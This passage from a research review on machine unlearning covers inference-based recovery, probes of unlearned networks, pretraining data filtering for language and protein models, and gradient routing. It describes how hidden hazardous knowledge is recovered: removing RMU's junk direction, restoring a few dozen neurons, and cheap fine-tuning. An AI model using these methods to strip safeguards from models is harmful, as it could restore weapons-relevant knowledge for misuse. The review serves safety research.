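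Some of the study's other figures fit the reversal poorly. After gradient ascent, the models answered 37% of the unedited high-scoring questions correctly but only 13% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest. Questions phrased as if they came from an authority had the highest average entanglement of the four phrasings, yet after gradient ascent the models answered them correctly more often than plain questions in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The negative correlations are also weak, since even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. It is plausible that gradient ascent affects connected facts most, but this evidence is tentative.

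### A theorem about robustness and retention

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, try to prove that overlap sets a limit on every unlearning method. They work with image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. To them, a concept such as "horse" is a region of internal activity, made up of all the patterns that lead the model to draw a horse. The theorem uses four quantities:

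- κ is the fraction of the target's region that other concepts share.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the altered model still draws the target.
- γ is a limit on how far the model's activity moves, on average, for prompts about other concepts.
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change for each unit that the activity moves.

Under the theorem's assumptions,

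γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

After unlearning, a prompt that used to produce a horse may do so with a probability of at most ε. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activity must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. A fraction κ of the horse region also belongs to concepts such as "donkey", and activity there moves too. Averaging over prompts for other concepts then gives the bound. If there is any overlap, a method cannot both remove horses perfectly (ε = 0) and leave activity for every other concept unchanged (γ = 0).

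The averaging step is open to doubt. It treats κ, a fraction of the horse region, as if at least the same fraction of all other prompts fell inside that region. In a model that covers thousands of concepts, most prompts have nothing to do with horses. The theorem also bounds movement inside the network, not damage to the pictures. L caps the damage a given movement can do, but a movement might do none, so experiments are needed to show whether pictures of donkeys get worse.

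The researchers tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, with horses, dogs, cats, bears and castles as targets. Some prompts named the target, some only hinted at it (a jockey at a racetrack hints at a horse), and others were for related concepts. The table gives averages for five of the methods. The original model drew the target for 58.7% of the prompts that only hinted at it.

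| Method | Direct prompts that no longer produced the target | Hints that still did | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

None of the 13 methods stopped more than 90% of direct prompts while preserving more than 80% of related concepts. SLD leaked less than STEREO and preserved about three times as much, so much of STEREO's damage must come from the method itself rather than from overlap between the erased concept and related ones.

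The damage tended to grow with overlap. The researchers estimated the overlap, κ, at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. With STEREO, the preservation of related concepts fell from 32% for castles to under 2% for dogs, and the other three targets lay in between, in order of their overlap. Four of those five targets are animals with similarly high overlap, so the researchers added five more, including snakes, trees and cars, and tested them with four methods. Average preservation then fell much less, from 65.0% to 58.8%, as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The overlap estimates also vary between models. Castles scored 0.72 in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers tested only ordinary objects, not harmful content.

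### Recovery by inference

Even a fact that has been completely deleted from a model can be recovered if the remaining facts imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family tree in which Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband and Wyatt Ross's father. Anyone who gets both facts out of a model can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child (assuming there are no stepchildren), even if that fact has been deleted. To prevent this, the developer must also remove at least one of the other two facts. If another set of facts leads to the same conclusion, perhaps through Wyatt's sister, the developer must remove at least one of those as well.

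The researchers call this stricter goal deep unlearning. A method achieves it if the target fact no longer follows from the retained facts under a given set of rules. The researchers built a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules such as the one that links Camila to Wyatt. They tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. The methods could remove a target fact without harming other facts. But when they had to make just one fact impossible to deduce from the rest, they either kept too many of its supporting facts or lost more than 20% of the unrelated ones.

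None of those methods includes a search for supporting facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) added one in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, which tested two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, on facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer outputs the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, may still output the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes and tried three forget sets. The first contained only these target facts. The second contained the targets and every supporting fact that the search had found. The third contained the targets and a minimum cut, which is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every route found. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it.

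The table gives the results for NPO. The first score runs from 0 (every supporting route is as strong as before) to 1 (all of them are broken). The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same, and the third is accuracy on a general reasoning test.

| Model | Forget set | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.79 | 89% | 90% |
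| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 65% | 88% |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 88% |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.57 | 90% | 75% |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.70 | 90% | 71% |

Removing every supporting fact gave Gemma a perfect score for broken routes, but only because the damaged model could no longer answer questions and so couldn't supply facts for any inference. The minimum cut gave a better balance, though it left many routes in Gemma usable. It also became less effective as the number of targets grew, and in Qwen the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The researchers checked the supporting facts with multiple-choice questions and did not retrain the models, so some of the broken routes may become usable again under the attacks that restored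 other unlearned facts.

A control model never trained on the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child could also deduce it, so an unlearned model that deduces it still matches the control. This illustrates Alkhatib and colleagues' objection to using a retrained model as the standard. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems and therefore choose the wrong baselines.

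Rules about family relationships are simple enough to list, but most inferences are less strict. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These make it likely but not certain that Mount Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites form craters too. An expert reasoning about chemistry or software combines many such clues, and a developer has no complete list of the inferences that would need to be blocked.

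### Hazardous and ordinary knowledge

How well a developer can separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary biology or computing depends partly on how much of it can be inferred from other knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the two are hard to separate because hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, writing styles and patterns of reasoning, so unlearning one tends to degrade the other. The overlap may be even closer in computing, since a programmer who can find and repair a security flaw understands much of what an attacker needs to exploit it. The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' tests scored above chance on WMDP, and general biology may explain part of that score, which is some indirect evidence that hazardous knowledge is hard to separate.

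On the other side, a dangerous procedure usually depends on details that general principles don't supply, such as exact quantities, conditions and the order of the steps. These details are more like Deeb and Roger's random birthdays than the Weasley family tree, because the surrounding facts give little help in guessing them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning* itself assumes that hazardous and harmless knowledge lie on different sides of a boundary, although close to it, and proposes mapping the harmless side so that unlearning can avoid it. Some methods also bring WMDP scores close to chance while hardly changing scores on the general test MMLU.

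The MMLU results are weaker support than they seem. Most MMLU subjects are far from virology or network security, so the test could miss damage to the fields closest to the target, where Wybitul and colleagues found the most. Also, in many of the models with low WMDP scores, the knowledge was only suppressed, not erased.

How well removal works probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A developer has a reasonable chance of removing a specific detail that nothing else implies, but much less chance of preserving ordinary expertise while removing the understanding that lets an expert fill in missing details. None of the controlled experiments tests this directly. Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from the rest of Wikipedia, whereas a developer worried about weapons has to separate one part of biology from another, where the overlap should be greater. In the linear example, raising the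 overlap from 0.8 to 0.99 more than quadruples how much the weights must change to remove the knowledge.

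## Measurements inside unlearned networks

Questioning a model reveals a fact only if the model still states it. Anyone with the weights can also record the model's internal activity as it processes the question, and that activity may contain an answer that never reaches the output. Researchers can then change the activity and see whether the answer returns to the output, much as shining light on tagged cells restored lost memories in mice.

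### Probes, comparisons and restored neurons

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word in its input. Each layer reads this list and adds a vector to it, and the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next word. A neuron computes one number from the list, its activation a, and adds a·w to the list, where w is a vector that stays fixed once training ends.

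A probe is a separate, much simpler program for reading information from the model's activity. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind, a linear probe, with an imaginary model of three neurons. If their average activity on text about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35], that vector gives a direction for cats. To score new activity, the researcher multiplies it by this vector, number by number, and adds the results. Activity of [0.4, 0, 0.2] scores 0.39, while [0, 0.9, 0] scores 0.

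To probe for facts, a researcher records the activity h on many true and false statements, then fits a direction p and a threshold b so that p·h is above b for the true ones. She tests the probe on held-out statements. Such probes can find information missing from a model's answers. For example, a model fine-tuned on random answers can fail a task that a linear probe on its activity still performs reliably. But the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. Running it on a model that never learned the material would show how much of its success comes from that training.

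A researcher can also give the same texts to the model before and after unlearning and compare the activity. If the average activity on hazardous text was m₀ before and is m₁ now, the difference m₁ − m₀ gives the main direction of the change. Scaled to length 1, it becomes û, and the researcher can remove it from the activity while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h·û)û

This removes the activity's component along û and keeps the rest. A more selective method returns a few chosen neurons to their state before unlearning and leaves the others unchanged.

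In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measured how much reading a model's internals adds to questioning it. They assembled 58 small fine-tuned add-ons that each gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as giving clues to a secret word without ever saying it. An AI auditor examined each altered model three times without being told what to look for. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the auditor was right in 40% of audits when it saw only the model's outputs, 61% when it could also push the activity along the main directions of the fine-tuning change, and 75% when it could read the neurons as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both carried out and graded the audits, so the exact percentages call for some caution. The hidden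 behaviours came from recent fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may be harder to find.

### RMU's junk vector

RMU was probably the first unlearning method that researchers analyzed in this way. It trains a model to produce the same random activation for every word of a hazardous text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) describes the trained model as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever it processes hazardous material, which makes its output incoherent.

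They ran the original and the unlearned model on a set of hazardous prompts, averaged each model's activity at the last word of the prompts, and took the difference between the averages as an estimate of the junk direction. Then they ran the unlearned model while preventing its layers from adding activity in that direction. Editing the weights can make the same change permanent, so one person could do it and share the repaired model. The method requires hazardous prompts but not answers to them. Łucki and colleagues' edit, which brought the RMU model's biology score back to the original level, also worked by removing one direction at each layer.

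RMU's loss would be lowest if the random vector replaced the original activity, leaving nothing for later layers to use. Training seems to have produced an easier solution, which adds a large vector to the original activity. Layers rescale the combined activity before processing it, so a very large addition shrinks the original part to almost nothing. Subtracting the added vector makes the original activity readable again.

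An unlearned model might instead have just learned to refuse. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested this on publicly available models that had unlearned hazardous biology by six methods, including RMU, NPO and gradient difference. Only one model, which used a variant of RMU, had a clean direction for refusal. Removing that direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but the knowledge did not come back. Something other than refusal was keeping the answers from appearing in that model, though a single usable case is weak evidence about the others.

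### Twenty-three models and 1,987 questions

Shone and Dunlap used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP to examine 23 public models, each produced by an unlearning method aimed at cybersecurity. In the usual form of the test, the model picks a letter from A to D. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that unlearning seemed to have worked by that measure, since scores had dropped towards chance and general performance had held up.

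The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. Although they could no longer pick the right letter reliably, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

This count could overstate or understate how much knowledge survives. A model that had never studied hacking would also rank some right answers first, because it would know something about computers and could reject options that made no sense. The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' tests, for example, did better than chance on hazardous biology. Running the new test on a model filtered in the same way for cybersecurity would show how far the 14 models score above one that never learned the material.

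The results for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, suggest that the count is too low. In models unlearned with these methods, the right answer came first on only 32% to 47% of questions. If those percentages refer to the same questions as the main count, these models are among the nine that seemed to have forgotten more. But when the researchers removed the one direction in which unlearning had shifted the activity, the right answer came first on 72% to 84% of questions. That direction was the same for every question, so it could not contain the answers to hundreds of different ones. Most of those answers must therefore have survived elsewhere in the model.

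### Noise in the calculation

The models that did best on the usual test had something like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times as active on such text as before, but still only weakly active on other text. Their output acted as noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. RMU's junk vector works in much the same way, so newer methods seem to use a similar solution.

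Shone and Dunlap connect this to the test's design. Developers train the model to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts, then test it on questions whose answers may not appear in those texts. If a method erased every fact in the collection and nothing else, the model would retain everything it had learned about cybersecurity from other sources, so its score might fall only slightly. But a method that trains the model to detect the subject and scramble its own calculations will lower the score on every question, including ones about facts the developers never tried to remove. A method that hides a whole subject can therefore rank above one that erases part of it.

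Low scores are an especially poor guide for a developer who plans to release the weights, because anyone can then search for the neurons that produce the noise.

### Suppression in late layers

Models trained to forget with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR showed a different pattern. They seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers, then suppress it shortly before the output. The four methods had strengthened neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50 but by a factor of hundreds for TAR. This also damaged the models' performance on text unrelated to cybersecurity. That damage may partly explain why NPO harmed Zephyr-7B's general ability more than RMU did.

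Late suppression resembles the case that *Do LLMs Really Forget?* analysed mathematically, in which the decoder masks information that remains in the backbone. That information might be detectable in the middle layers.

The researchers also returned selected neurons to their earlier state. In several of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen made some of the lost answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

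Even with that control, restoring neurons from the original model could in principle put back the missing knowledge itself. The same doubt applies to the rats whose fear returned when light strengthened their weakened synapses. A few dozen neurons could hardly store the answers to many unrelated questions, so if many answers returned, the altered neurons had most likely been blocking them. The argument is weaker if only a few answers returned. Removing a direction is better evidence because it adds nothing to the model.

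Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They studied public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe their questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and say that they strictly filtered out sensitive information before publishing them. The recovered answers are therefore evidence that background knowledge survived, but a working exploit takes much more. Inc. Russia adds that the results concern particular models and methods, and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

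### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

If unlearning leaves the internal patterns mostly intact, the knowledge should be easy to bring back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested this with six unlearning methods and two language models, on text, code and mathematics. The researchers compared each model's activity before and after unlearning, and again after a short round of retraining.

One of their measures is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which checks whether texts that produced similar activity before still do so afterwards. Let each row of X hold the original model's activity on one text, and each row of Y the altered model's activity on the same text. After subtracting the average row from each table, the score in its linear form is

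CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if Y is a rotated or rescaled copy of X, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Because CKA subtracts the average activity, it can't detect a change that is the same for every text. If unlearning adds the same junk vector to every text's activity, CKA stays at 1 even though the model can no longer answer. The researchers therefore also measured how far the activity had shifted as a whole. A large shift with a high CKA would be a sign of suppression, because the activity has moved but the relations between the texts have survived.

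In the reversible cases, the model's output collapsed but its internal features remained, and brief fine-tuning restored the old behaviour. The paper also explains mathematically how small changes to the weights near the output can make a model look as if it has forgotten. Irreversible forgetting damaged the internal patterns more deeply and tended to damage the rest of the model too. Forgetting that was both targeted and irreversible was very hard to achieve, with one apparent example.

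These measurements show how far a model has moved from its original state, not how close it is to a model that never learned the material. A badly damaged model can be far from both. A model can also match all the outputs of one that never learned the material and still differ from it internally. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes an experiment with two models trained to copy the outputs of a third that had never had a certain capability. One copy started from weights that already encoded the capability, and the other from random weights. Both matched the third model's outputs, but the first quickly relearned the capability, while the second relearned it about as slowly as the third model.

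The post concludes that robust unlearning requires enough damage to the old structure, but that such damage does not guarantee it. It also suggests that researchers are unlikely to find an efficient way to unlearn robustly after training. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since untried methods might damage the right structure more precisely.

### Where a fact is stored

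Researchers could damage the right structure more easily if they knew where it was. For several years, most of them thought it was hopeless to look at single neurons, because superposition makes it hard to match neurons to features. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that this view has recently changed. In 2023, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

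Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only the answer, "John", which the neuron adds in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

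They also switched off neurons to find out how many a fact depends on. For 15 of 18 test facts, they had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong. That is less than 0.1% of the neurons in a model of this size, and most of them represented ideas related to the fact. When the researchers interfered with the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. It had lost the answer but still had enough other information to choose another famous Latin American writer.

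A fact can be concentrated in a tiny share of a network's neurons that are also used for other knowledge. Someone who deletes the "John" neuron to remove knowledge of a hacking tool may also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. Even a developer who finds every neuron that a fact uses can't assume those neurons are safe to delete.

Researchers disagree about whether knowing where a network stores knowledge helps to remove it. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) examined methods that change only the weights where the target knowledge seems to be. In controlled experiments, it found that no particular set of weights has to change for unlearning to work, which undermines the main reason for looking for such a set.

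*Mechanistic Unlearning* found that where unlearning is applied in a network can matter a great deal, depending on how researchers choose the location. Some methods select the parts of the network that most affect its output. Others look for the mechanism that retrieves the fact, an internal lookup that takes in a subject, such as an athlete, and supplies an attribute, such as his sport. Unlearning aimed at the lookup worked better when the questions changed format, made the facts harder to relearn, and did less damage to other knowledge.

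The two findings may reflect how researchers score the removal of facts more than where the facts are. A change at many different points in a network's calculations can stop an answer from reaching the output, so a study that counts a missing answer as success will find that many locations work equally well. The place where the model stores a fact should matter most in a test that tries to recover it. A fair comparison would put the same facts in known places in a network, unlearn them there and elsewhere, and run the same relearning attack on every version.

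### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can find only the kind of pattern it was built to find. Suppose that two numbers inside a network, x and y, are each either 1 or −1, and that a statement is true when they are equal. True statements produce (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so comparing the averages reveals no difference. No straight line separates the groups either, so every linear probe will get some statements wrong. But the product of x and y is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, and a later layer of the network might compute it.

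A more complicated probe would solve this example, but it would need more training data and would be more likely to learn the answers for itself. A code could also be arbitrarily complicated. In the Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a related concern about Cammarata's results, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it.

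Probes also measure only the activity produced by the texts the researcher supplies. In a model with a backdoor like the ones Shone and Dunlap found, cybersecurity text triggers the noise, so a probe trained on such text may find nothing. The information is still in the weights, and a question that doesn't trigger the noise could extract it.

Reading the weights directly would avoid having to choose texts for the measurement. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) moves toward this with a framework meant to study more exactly how robust erasure is, even where concepts share neurons.

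For large models, investigators can at least test what a probe can miss. They can teach a model some invented facts, suppress them by a known method, and check whether the probe still detects them. Deeb and Roger tested their fine-tuning attack in this way by hiding birthdays in half of a model's layers. If the probe finds the suppressed facts but not the ones that unlearning targeted, that is some evidence that the targeted facts aren't hidden in a similar way, but not that they aren't hidden in some other way.

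## Training experiments that keep knowledge out or in a removable part

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, and most methods leave much of that knowledge in place. A developer who controls training can also filter the hazardous text out of the training data, confine what the model learns from that text to removable weights, or train a fresh network to copy a model that has already unlearned.

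### Filtering text for language models

A filtered model is a never-trained control that people can use. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of terms that a language model drew from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of the terms to need a closer look, and these stay in.
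2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it rates as probably hazardous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, about 8.4% of documents. A stricter and a milder version of the filter differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, where the milder one used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had caught.

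The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on the biology questions in WMDP. The filtered models did no better than chance when the test did not show the answer options, and they showed no loss of general ability. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activity when it processes the target subject, lowered scores on multiple-choice questions more than filtering did.

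Filtering worked better against retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted this training better than any other model in the comparison. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

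The figure of 10,000 steps depends on the attack's settings and on what counts as recovery. The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues tested needed only 126 steps at their largest step size to exceed 60% on the same subject.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

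Filtering training data may work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, whose training data had been filtered for toxic and other harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small subset of documents. Their own evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions on one subject, given to models of one size that had not been trained to follow instructions.

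In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six kinds of classifier and scored five of them on documents written by a language model; the exception was a search for listed names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest at 0.96 out of 1, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Training on data filtered by these two classifiers combined produced a model with slightly more knowledge of these weapons than one trained without a filter. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ from the invented test documents.

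Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's small advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

### Filtering viruses from protein models

Protein language models train on chains of amino acids instead of sentences, learning to fill in amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of some open-weight biological models already leave viruses out of the training data, because a model with good knowledge of viruses might help someone design a dangerous virus.

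In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They used the full database for some and versions without certain viral proteins for others. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the entries.

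The filtered models filled in missing amino acids in non-viral proteins about as well as unfiltered models did, but they did worse on viral proteins at every model size, and the gap widened as the models grew. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, scoring 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

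The average combines very different results for different viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to fill in amino acids. The filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one on mutations in the influenza family. A developer worried about influenza would therefore have gained little on this measure, even though the filter had removed every influenza protein.

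The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out of training. Performance returned almost completely at every model size. For the largest model, full recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Smaller models cost less to restore, and the researchers think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. The fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins.

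The team fine-tuned a filtered model only on permitted data, laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the model's gap to the original unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations, though an unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead. A model never trained on a subject can evidently improve at it by learning a related one.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than ESM-2's developers did, which probably made the filter look weaker than it would after full training. They also tested only one family of models, which is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, and their scores do not measure anyone's ability to cause harm. Scale, which supplies data for AI training, reports a similar weakness in open-weight biological models such as Evo 2, whose hidden layers may retain harmful knowledge despite filtering. That knowledge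 would have to come from sequences the filter missed or from patterns that dangerous viruses share with permitted organisms.

### Why one filter looks more durable than the other

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as highly resistant to fine-tuning, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't durable. But the amounts of computation behind these conclusions are similar. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

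6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 13 × 10^18 operations

Full recovery of the largest protein model took between 14 × 10^18 and 24 × 10^18 operations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the attack on the language model would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text.

Most of the disagreement comes from using different standards of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as defences added after training. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker had the resources to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

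The two attacks also differ in how easily someone could get the data. Most viral protein sequences are public. Good text on hazardous biology is harder to collect, and WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, though they say nobody understands well how much effort a truly dangerous collection would take. If they are right, a filtered language model's protection comes largely from the scarcity of the text and would weaken if someone published a good collection.

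The difference between the tasks may also matter. Fine-tuning a protein model on viral sequences trains it directly for the test, which is to fill in other viral sequences. A language model trained on biology papers has to learn facts that happen to answer the test questions, and the papers may not contain some of those facts.

Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one group of viruses from the data mostly affected predictions for that group, which they consider encouraging. The models needed data from a family of viruses to predict it well, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might help where filtering alone does not.

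### Confining knowledge to reserved weights

A developer who filters her data gets a model without the knowledge, even for users who need it. She also has to find the hazardous text before training. Another approach keeps the text but controls which weights can learn from it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) introduced the general technique, which lets a developer choose where in a network each piece of text causes changes. In a simple version, the training step for weight i on a text x becomes

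θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·mᵢ(x)·∇ᵢL(x)

where mᵢ(x) is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. After training, the developer deletes the weights reserved for the hazardous subject. Han and colleagues did something similar in mice when they influenced which amygdala cells would store a fear and then killed those cells.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a few neurons in every layer, along with some of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words. They then sort the training text into three groups:

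| Text | Weights that run | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The rule for hazardous text keeps the text's content out of the shared weights. Training on harmless text follows a different rule, which trains the shared weights to work without the reserved ones, so the model still functions after the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

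The researchers used selective gradient masking (SGTM) to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for that knowledge. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broader filter.

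They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Broader filter | 350 | 92 million |

With the broader filter as the control, Ebbinghaus's formula gives RMU a saving of 86% and SGTM a saving of zero. The SGTM model was slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its relearning, so the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM caught up at about the same rate as the model trained without biology articles.

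### Mislabelled text

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the hazardous text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of this text, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Flagging fewer documents would let more hazardous text through, and the whole network learns from whatever the filter misses.

SGTM can limit the damage because training on labelled biology articles makes some of the reserved neurons useful for predicting biology. An unlabelled biology article then tends to produce larger relative changes in those neurons than in the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this tendency directly in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target.

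They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the shared weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, in the unlabelled group and deleted the reserved weights after training. The remaining model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million missed tokens. Leakage fell as model size increased across the four sizes tested, from 8 to 64 million weights.

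The method protects against text that a developer leaves unlabelled. Text she confidently labels as harmless is different because it trains the shared weights while the reserved ones are off. Shilov and colleagues therefore left most of the text unlabelled, including 90% of the Wikipedia articles on subjects other than biology.

Confining knowledge slows learning somewhat. On Wikipedia, SGTM needed 5 or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. In the bilingual experiment, its English was about as good as a filtered model's was 80% of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, and biology made up nearly 4% of their training text, probably a larger share than hazardous material would. They also expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply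 the missing information in a prompt.

### GRAM's four modules

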